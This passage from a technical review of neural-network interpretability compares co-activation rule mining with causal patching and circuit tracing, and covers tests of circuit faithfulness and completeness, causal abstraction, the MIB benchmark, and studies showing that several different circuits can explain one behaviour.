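Chen and colleagues run both tests and classify each edge by which of them finds it. When the five-unit network's original input is (1, 1) and the counterfactual is (0, 0), only the test for necessity finds the edges from A and C to D, so those edges form an AND gate. Both tests find the edges from D and E to y, which form an ADDER gate. The two tests need comparable thresholds, or some ADDER edges will pass only one test and look like part of another gate. In language models, Chen and colleagues found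 that OR gates typically join backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often join paths for different necessary functions.

### Strength and direction

The rule {A, C} → D depends on the inputs being exactly 0 or 1. If x1 is 2 and x2 is 0, D is active without C. If x1 is 0.4 and x2 is 1, A and C are both active but D is not, because 2 × 0.4 + 1 is less than 2. A table of ones and zeros would show these cases as exceptions but would not show that D depends on a weighted sum. Patching preserves the strength of an activation because it copies the numerical value.

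The arrow in D → A runs from output to input, against the flow of computation. It does not mean that D affects A, since setting D to zero leaves A unchanged. Fischer and colleagues chose this direction by starting from the labels, so it is not evidence of which unit affects the other.

Some methods described as causal also produce arrows in both directions. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, suppresses a group of neurons by gradually changing the network's input, then tests which other neurons change. Unlike setting a neuron to zero, this keeps the network in states that real inputs can produce. But in a small network built by hand to tell which quadrant a point lies in, the most immediate links ran in both directions between a quadrant's neuron and two earlier neurons.

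Changing the input brings back the problem of common causes. In the five-unit network, lowering x1 to suppress B also lowers A and switches D off, so this test would link B to D. Bleher found that untrained networks gave structures about as large as trained ones, so the size of a structure does not show that the network learned it.

### Removing the weights that the rules pick out

Fischer and colleagues tested some of their rules by intervention. For each class in VGG-S, they zeroed the weights connecting the class to the neurons that their rules linked to it in FC7, the last hidden layer. For comparison, they also zeroed random sets of equally many weights into the class. For every class, accuracy fell much further when they zeroed the weights chosen by the rules, in most cases to zero.

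This is good evidence that the selected FC7 neurons matter to their class, but weaker evidence that rule mining is a good way to select them. A random set probably includes many neurons that are seldom active on images of the class, so removing their weights would change little. A stricter test would compare the selected neurons with others that are equally active on those images but appear in none of the class's rules.

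After the change, the network often chose a closely related class, such as "dumbbell" instead of "barbell". Any intervention that lowers only one class's score could have this effect, so the result adds little support for the rules.

The experiment also does not test the chains through earlier layers. In the totem pole chain, for example, the FC6 group might contribute almost nothing to the FC7 group. A researcher could check this by setting the weights between the two groups to zero and measuring how much the FC7 group's activity falls, again comparing the result with the effect of removing weights from equally active neurons.

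A stricter control is to test the same neurons on inputs where, according to the rule, they should not matter. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) does this for a model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. It uses decision trees to describe when each neuron is active, for instance when a square is a legal move because of pieces along a certain diagonal. The researchers set the neurons for one such pattern to zero in positions where that pattern makes the square legal, and also in positions where only a different pattern does. If the description is right, the probability the model gives the square should fall in the first set of positions but not much in the second.

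### An overlap that chance can explain

*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) directly compares co-activation with ablation in Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells. Kendiukhov ablated 120 autoencoder features, recorded which later features changed, and compared these targets with those in an earlier co-activation graph. That graph used pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two features are active together than they would be if they were independent.

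Between 91% and 95% of the ablation targets were also co-activation targets, and Kendiukhov concludes that this validates both methods. But the co-activation graph included nearly all 4,608 features in each of these layers.

| Layers | Share of all features that are co-activation targets | Share of ablation targets that are co-activation targets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 89.0% | 90.6% |
| 5 to 11 | 94.8% | 94.8% |
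| 11 to 17 | 91.3% | 91.7% |

Features picked at random would have overlapped almost as much. The two graphs also had no source features in common, so the comparison did not test any connections. A better study would start from the same source features and check whether pairs with stronger co-activation are more likely to pass the ablation test.

Mazur and colleagues' experiment with white stop signs is a fairer comparison. Features chosen by co-activation corrected the colour nearly as well as those from the attribution graph, but did more damage to the object.

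### What rules can find

Co-activation rules have an advantage over causal tracing because a set of rules summarises a whole dataset, while an attribution graph explains one prompt. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues designed their method to find a small set of rules that together cover a graph network's decisions on all its inputs, rather than the rules that individually best predict a class.

Rule mining also needs no counterfactual inputs. Changing "parents" to "parent" gives a clean counterfactual for verb agreement, but choosing one for a photograph of a pug is much harder, because removing the dog also removes its fur, its shadow and everything else that identifies it.

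Rules can also pick out groups that tests of single units miss. Suppose two units, G and H, are both active whenever x1 is on, and the output is

z = 1 − ReLU(1 − G − H)

When G and H are both 1, z is 1. Removing either unit alone leaves z at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. Patching one unit at a time would therefore give each unit a score of zero. The rule z → {G, H} has no exceptions, so a researcher who mined it would know to test the two together.

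Without such a hint, the researcher would have to search through combinations. Bleher's method shortens that search by building larger groups only from links that have already passed, so it would miss a pair like G and H if neither passed alone.

Finally, rules can show what classes share, as they did for the dog breeds in VGG-S. *Exploring the Inner Life of Neural Networks with Robust Rules* also reports a group of neurons that were active for both triumphal arches and mosques. Rule mining looks for such shared groups directly, though a researcher could also find them by tracing many images of each class and comparing the results.

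### Combining rules, weights and patching

The two approaches make different errors, so a researcher could use them in sequence:

1. Mine rules to find groups of units that are active together across the dataset.
2. Use the weights to remove pairs with no path between them.
3. Patch the remaining units and connections, separately and together.

For D in the five-unit network, the co-activation rules give A, B and C, and checking the weights rules out B. Patching then shows that removing either A or C switches D off, and that restoring D takes both. This recovers the real circuit into D, an AND gate with inputs A and C. A researcher can test every subset of a small group, since five units have only 31 nonempty subsets.

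In large networks, the weights rule out far fewer pairs. They still rule out some in a convolutional network, where a unit at the top left of one layer often has no path to a unit at the bottom right of the next. But fully connected layers have a weight between every pair of neurons, and in a transformer almost any unit can reach any later one through the residual stream. The researcher would then have to choose which connections to ignore, and *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* shows that weight size is an unreliable way to choose.

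The rules also limit what the later steps can find. Because the rules list only active units, they would tend to leave out units that inhibit the one being traced, such as curve detectors of the opposite orientation in InceptionV1. The researcher would have to use the weights or attribution scores to add these units.

Ameisen and colleagues combined parts of this procedure when they adjusted virtual weights by how often the connected features are active together, which favours connections that the model actually uses. But *Circuit Insights* (2025) points out that the adjusted weights can differ greatly from the original ones and depend on the dataset used to measure co-activation.

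In the closest match, *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) used co-activation to form groups of features and interventions to test them. They ran Gemma 2 2B on prompts about the capitals, currencies and languages of ten countries. They linked autoencoder features in neighbouring layers if their activations had a correlation above 0.9 across the tokens of a prompt, then removed features active on more than 1% of ordinary text. The remaining connected groups included one for China and one for capital cities.

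In one test of the groups, suppressing the China group and amplifying the Nigeria group made the model answer "Abuja" when asked for China's capital. The table compares changing whole groups with changing only the most influential feature for each country or type of fact.

| What they changed | Success with groups | Success with single features |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 96% | 83% |
| Type of fact | 93% | 83% |
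| Both | 90% | 75% |

The groups clearly affect the answers. But changing a group alters more features than the baseline does, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of choosing features by co-activation from the effect of changing more of them. Deng and colleagues also selected the groups partly by hand, using the effects of ablating them. On verb tasks, such as giving a verb's past tense or antonym, changing both the verb and the task succeeded only 19% of the time.

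The links between features in each group are less certain than the group's effect. Two features that are active only on the word "China" have a correlation of exactly 1 across the prompt, whether or not one feeds the other. Deng and colleagues did not check the weights between features or test the links one at a time, so their experiments do not show how the features in a group are connected. No published study seems to have mined rules, filtered them by weights and then patched the remaining connections.

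## Testing whether a traced circuit is right and whether it is the only one

A circuit that reproduces a behaviour on its own can still be wrong. It may leave out units that the network would use if others failed, or include units that do nothing. It may also be one of many subgraphs that reproduce the behaviour equally well.

### Completeness and minimality

Faithfulness alone is too weak a test, as the pair G and H shows. Either one is enough to keep the output z at 1, so the circuit with only G, the circuit with only H, and the circuit with both all have a faithfulness of 1.

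Wang and colleagues proposed two further criteria when they traced the indirect-object circuit. Let C be the circuit, M the full model, K any set of units in the circuit, and C∖K the circuit with K also ablated.

- Completeness: |m(C∖K) − m(M∖K)| is small for every K.
- Minimality: for every unit v in C, there is some K without v for which |m(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − m(C∖K)| is large.

The circuit with only G fails the test of completeness because ablating G lowers the circuit's output to 0, while H keeps the full model's output at 1. The circuit with both units passes this test. It also passes the test of minimality because removing G after H lowers the output from 1 to 0, even though removing G alone changes nothing.

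Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 heads kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. They could not test completeness on every subset of the heads, since there are about 67 million. Removing random sets of heads or whole classes changed the circuit and the model by similar amounts, but a search for the worst sets found some that affected the two very differently, so the circuit is not complete. To test minimality, they looked for a set of other heads whose removal would make each head's contribution visible. They found one for every head, though the effect was sometimes only about 1% of the original logit difference. A smaller circuit they built for comparison matched the full model more closely, so it would look better on a test of faithfulness alone, but it did worse on completeness.

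Other researchers define completeness and minimality differently. For Barez and colleagues, completeness is how much of a behaviour the identified units account for. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* defines minimality as the share of the model's edges that the circuit keeps.

### Averages that hide errors

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on the ablation, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* showed for the indirect-object circuit. It also depends on how researchers average over inputs. Suppose the fully ablated model scores 0 on each of two sentences. The full model scores 4 on the first and 0.5 on the second, while the circuit scores 4 and 2. Dividing the circuit's score by the full model's for each sentence and then averaging gives a faithfulness of (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. Dividing the circuit's average score by the full model's average gives 3/2.25, or about 1.3.

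Errors can also cancel when scores are averaged. If the model scores 3 on each of two sentences and the circuit scores 5 and 1, both average 3, although the circuit is off by 2 each time. In a 2024 study cited in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the indirect-object circuit failed systematically on some harmless inputs.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* replaces the single score with statistical tests. One test checks whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to have the higher score on a random input. Another checks whether the rest of the model, with the circuit ablated, still carries information about the full model's output. The researchers tested six circuits from earlier papers. Circuits that people had built into a network met the criteria, while those found in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

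A circuit that fails a strict test can still be useful. Barez and colleagues observe that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, because many behaviours rely on several redundant pathways. Passing a test can also be weak evidence that a circuit is right. The circuit that scored 5 and 1 in the example above would pass the first test, since it scores higher than the model on one sentence and lower on the other.

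### Proofs that cover every input

Tests on a sample don't show what happens on other inputs, but for a small network a proof can cover them all. If we keep only A, C and D in the five-unit network and set B and E to zero, the output falls by exactly the value of E, which equals x1 whenever x1 is positive. So for all inputs between 0 and 1, the circuit's error is at most 1.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* aims for guarantees of this kind using software that verifies properties of neural networks. These guarantees become much harder to prove as networks grow, because each ReLU can be on or off. Five units have at most 32 on/off patterns, but 1,000 units can have more than 10³⁰⁰. Even when a circuit is guaranteed to agree with the model, other circuits may agree with it too. G and H are interchangeable, so any guarantee for the circuit with only G would also hold for the one with only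 H.

### Causal abstraction

Faithfulness concerns which units matter, not what they compute. Causal abstraction is a stricter standard that requires the researcher to write down an algorithm, match each variable to a part of the network, and show that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part.

An interchange intervention tests whether a model matches a proposed algorithm. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a model that adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. Adding 17 and 25 involves a carry, but adding 30 and 47 does not. If we run the algorithm on 17 + 25 but set the carry to its value from 30 + 47, it returns 32 instead of 42. We then copy the activity thought to represent the carry from the model's run on 30 + 47 into its run on 17 + 25. If the model also returns 32, this supports the match. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such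 input pairs on which the algorithm and the model give the same result.

A wrong algorithm can still score well. The earlier claim that D in the five-unit network represents whether x2 is on, combined with the formula y = x1 + 3 × x1 × D, gives the right output for all four on/off combinations of x1 and x2. There are 16 ways to choose one combination to run and one to copy D from, and this algorithm correctly predicts the output for 12 of them, or 75%. The correct claim, that D represents whether x1 and x2 are both on, predicts all 16.

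Mueller and colleagues tested two such algorithms in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using only questions the models answered correctly. For multiple-choice science questions, they proposed that the model first finds the position of the right answer, then retrieves its letter. At the best layer, the best method for each model matched the position variable with 88% accuracy in Gemma and 84% in Llama. For addition, the best accuracy for the carry variable was only 44% in Gemma and 65% in Llama. The models may not carry the one as people do, or the methods may have missed the right part of the network.

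Distributed alignment search, which did best overall, learns directions in a layer's activity by maximising this same accuracy on training examples. A high score on those examples would therefore be weak evidence of a match, so researchers need to test it on new examples.

### A benchmark for circuit-finding methods

Researchers who propose a new method often choose their own tasks and metrics, which makes their results hard to compare. Mueller and colleagues built the MIB benchmark so that methods could be tested with the same tasks, counterfactual inputs and metrics. It has four tasks: sentences like the one about Mary and John, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions. They used four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and a fifth model trained to contain a known circuit.

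MIB tests each method at many circuit sizes. For shares of the model's edges from 0.1% to 100%, the researchers find a circuit C_k and measure its faithfulness f(C_k). They then compute two areas:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when circuits do the task more strongly. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is lowest when circuits behave like the full model. If every circuit produced twice the model's effect, CPR would be 2 and CMD would be 1.

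The table shows CMD (lower is better) for three combinations of task and model. The first column of scores is for the model with the known circuit and measures how well each method ranks that circuit's edges above the others. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

| Method | Known circuit | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Harder science, Llama 3.1 8B |
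|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Patching each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Learned masks | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average over both metrics. Patching each edge gives the exact effect of removing it, while EAP only estimates that effect. Yet patching did much worse than EAP on Qwen, and it ranked the known circuit's edges worse than random scores did. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons: they had to patch on fewer examples, and the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many together.

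These areas depend very little on the small circuits that people can read. Circuits with up to 1% of the model's edges cover a hundredth of the range of k, while circuits with more than half of the edges cover half of it. A method whose circuits did nothing with up to 1% of the edges and worked perfectly from 2% upwards would have a CMD of about 0.015, as good as the best scores in the table. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives an example of how much methods can differ on small circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, ACDC's circuits for a copying task had an average accuracy of 88%, while EAP-IG's circuits of the same size reached 2%. EAP-IG needed five times as many edges to reach 60%. ACDC was not among the methods Mueller and colleagues compared.

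### What the shared task improved

Later in 2025, three other teams entered a competition based on MIB with eight new methods for finding circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports notable gains.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, used EAP-IG scores as starting values for learned edge masks, then averaged the resulting scores with those from EAP and both versions of EAP-IG. On hidden test data for three combinations of task and model, this raised the average CPR from 1.59 for EAP-IG to 1.83. A CPR above 1 means that the circuits exaggerate the behaviour, so the gain came from finding edges that strengthen it further. The average CMD was 0.03 for both methods, so the combined method did not match the model more closely.

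A second team noticed that an edge's EAP-IG score could be positive on one sample of a task and negative on another. They repeatedly resampled the training data and dropped edges whose sign was unstable. They also reserved part of the circuit for edges with positive scores, and chose edges by solving an optimisation problem instead of greedily. On eight of the nine combinations they entered, their CMD was within 0.03 of the best standard method's. On the ninth, colour questions in Llama, it was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP.

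A third team scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. Their method did well on GPT-2 small but gave a CMD of 0.57 for the same task in Qwen. Arad and colleagues consider averaging several methods promising, though Mondorf and colleagues tested it only on models of up to 0.5 billion parameters.

### Many valid explanations for one network

An edge whose score changes sign between samples may appear in the circuit in one run but not the next. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a 2025 paper by Méloux and colleagues that found high variance in gradient-based scores like those of EAP-IG. The circuit a researcher publishes may therefore depend on which examples were sampled.

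More data would reduce this noise, but it would not help if several circuits are equally valid. In another 2025 paper, Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on Boolean functions such as "exactly one input is on" and enumerated every candidate explanation. They first searched for circuits and found several that made no errors, each with several possible interpretations. They also started from algorithms and found several that passed the test of causal abstraction on the same network. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with the size of the network.

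For example, the circuit with only G and the circuit with only H both reproduce the behaviour, and neither is more correct. The completeness test reveals the problem here, but nobody can test every subset in a large model.

### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examines whether different circuits in larger models reflect different mechanisms. It uses the five Pythia models from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In each prompt, five words come before a target word, ten other words follow, and then the first five are repeated. The model has to continue with the target, as an induction head would.

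The task stays the same whatever the words are, so the researchers varied how common the words were in Pythia's training data. They made four frequency bands of 703 lowercase words each, with matching word lengths, and a control condition that sampled from all four bands according to frequency. They ran ACDC three times for each condition and model, with new prompts each time. With five conditions and five models, this gave 75 circuits.

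Each circuit did better than 100 random sets of edges of the same size. Removing the circuit reduced the model's accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and to less than half a percent in the other six.

The models initially seemed to use different circuits for rare and common words. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were bigger. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits kept 3.2% of the edges for the rarest frequency band and 2.5% for the most common. Circuits for rarer words also transferred better, scoring 92.1% on common words, while circuits for common words scored 71.7% on rarer ones. Two circuits from the same band shared more edges than two from different bands.

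To test what the differing edges did, the researchers then took the edges found in all five conditions as a shared core for each model. They added the edges found in only one band to this core and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others. In the table, overlap is the number of edges two circuits share, divided by the number that occur in either.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Rise on the same band | Rise on other conditions |
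|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 |

In Pythia-1.4B, edges that seemed specific to one band helped the other conditions 97% as much as they helped that band. The differences in structure were also mostly noise from the search. Only 21–27% of the edges in the circuits appeared in all three runs on the same band, yet a circuit from one run worked as well on another run's data as on its own.

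In the four larger models, adding the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of what the shared core lacked. Once these were present, edges from a single band added almost nothing. Either set could therefore make up for the other's absence, as G and H can. ACDC has to keep one such route but may remove the rest, and a small change in the prompts can change which one it keeps. The researchers call the result phantom specialisation.

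The small remaining advantage on the same band, at most 0.03, disappeared when they replaced activity with zeros, which they take as a sign that the original ablation had caused it. But with zeros the circuits in the three largest models hardly worked, so any advantage would have been hard to see. The experiment rules out a large difference in how these models copy rare and common words, but not a very small one.

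They also copied the residual stream at the last position from one prompt to another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied activity at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts were in the same band. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because copying worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M. By then, the stream may already contain the answer, however the model found it.

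The one clear effect of word frequency was on how early the models settled on the answer. When the researchers converted the stream to logits after each layer, they found that this happened after 61–72% of the layers for common words and 78–90% for rare words. They could not explain the delay.

### Edges that nobody selected

The same study found that a common test, the source-level test, makes circuits look better than they are. Suppose a circuit contains only one of an attention head's 200 edges to later units. A source-level test keeps all 200 because the head belongs to the circuit. An edge-level test keeps only the one edge and replaces what the head sends along the other 199.

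In Pythia-1.4B, the core shared by all five conditions had an accuracy of about 12% in the edge-level test and 97% in the source-level test. This 85-percentage-point difference was the largest of the five models, and the smallest was 22 points. A source-level test can therefore give an incomplete set of edges a nearly perfect score. The shared cores are deliberately incomplete, however, so these differences don't show that the scores of published circuits are inflated by as much. The researchers recommend testing edges, running the search at least three times, and keeping the edges that most runs select.

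### Would the test have noticed a real difference?

A study that finds no difference needs evidence that it could have detected one, so the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, the model had to either copy the word that had followed the query word earlier or ignore the prompt and answer from a table it had memorised in training. Prompts for the two rules could be identical apart from the cue.

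Seven of the models learned both rules. In six, removing attention heads impaired copying but not the memorised answers, and removing MLP blocks did the reverse. This established, before anyone searched for circuits, that the two rules used different parts of the network.

The researchers then applied the same search and tests to these six models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules overlapped by only 0.211, compared with 0.141 expected by chance for circuits of those sizes. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

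The control shows that the method can detect separate mechanisms when one relies on attention and the other on MLP blocks. Two mechanisms in a large language model might share many attention heads, and the control does not show whether the method would separate those.

The researchers also traced 75 circuits for subject–verb agreement, using nouns from different frequency bands. Edges specific to one band again transferred well, at 94–99% for the three bands with matched word lengths. But circuits for rare nouns were not consistently bigger than those for common nouns, and in four of the five models they did not transfer better. Those two patterns may therefore be limited to the copying task.

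### One circuit for several mechanisms

The opposite error is also possible, because a single faithful circuit can combine several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) show this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. Their tasks included addition and entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box.

One study used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each of two tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, keeping 5% of the edges. It then repeated the search on an equal mix of examples from both tasks.

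| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition circuit failed on entity-binding examples and vice versa, so the model probably handles the two tasks differently. But the mixed circuit worked on both tasks, and the mixture could not be detected from its score. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% were only in the addition circuit and 55% were only in the entity-binding circuit.

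Even for a single task, a model can use several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues wrote versions of four tasks with the same rule but different wording, difficulty or subject matter. For each of 136 pairs of versions across three models, they tested whether each version's circuit stayed faithful on the other version. Both circuits stayed faithful in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for naming the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own examples but only 0.27 when the model was asked for the eighth object.

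This is better evidence of different mechanisms than a difference in edges would be, because it concerns what the circuits do. However, Rai and colleagues judged whether a failure was larger than chance by resampling the test examples, which doesn't show how much the result would change if they repeated the search. The 86 pairs with one-way transfer are also ambiguous, because one version may need everything the other needs and something more, as copying rare words seemed to.

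To address this, Rai and colleagues compute EAP-IG scores for each example separately, cluster examples with similar scores and find one circuit per cluster. In all four tasks and three models, this produced groups whose circuits were faithful to different examples, without labels for the versions. They treat the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms. Because the clusters depend on gradient-based scores for single examples, some may reflect noise in those scores. A researcher could check this by repeating the search within each group and testing the circuits on the other groups' examples, as the study of 75 circuits did for its frequency bands.
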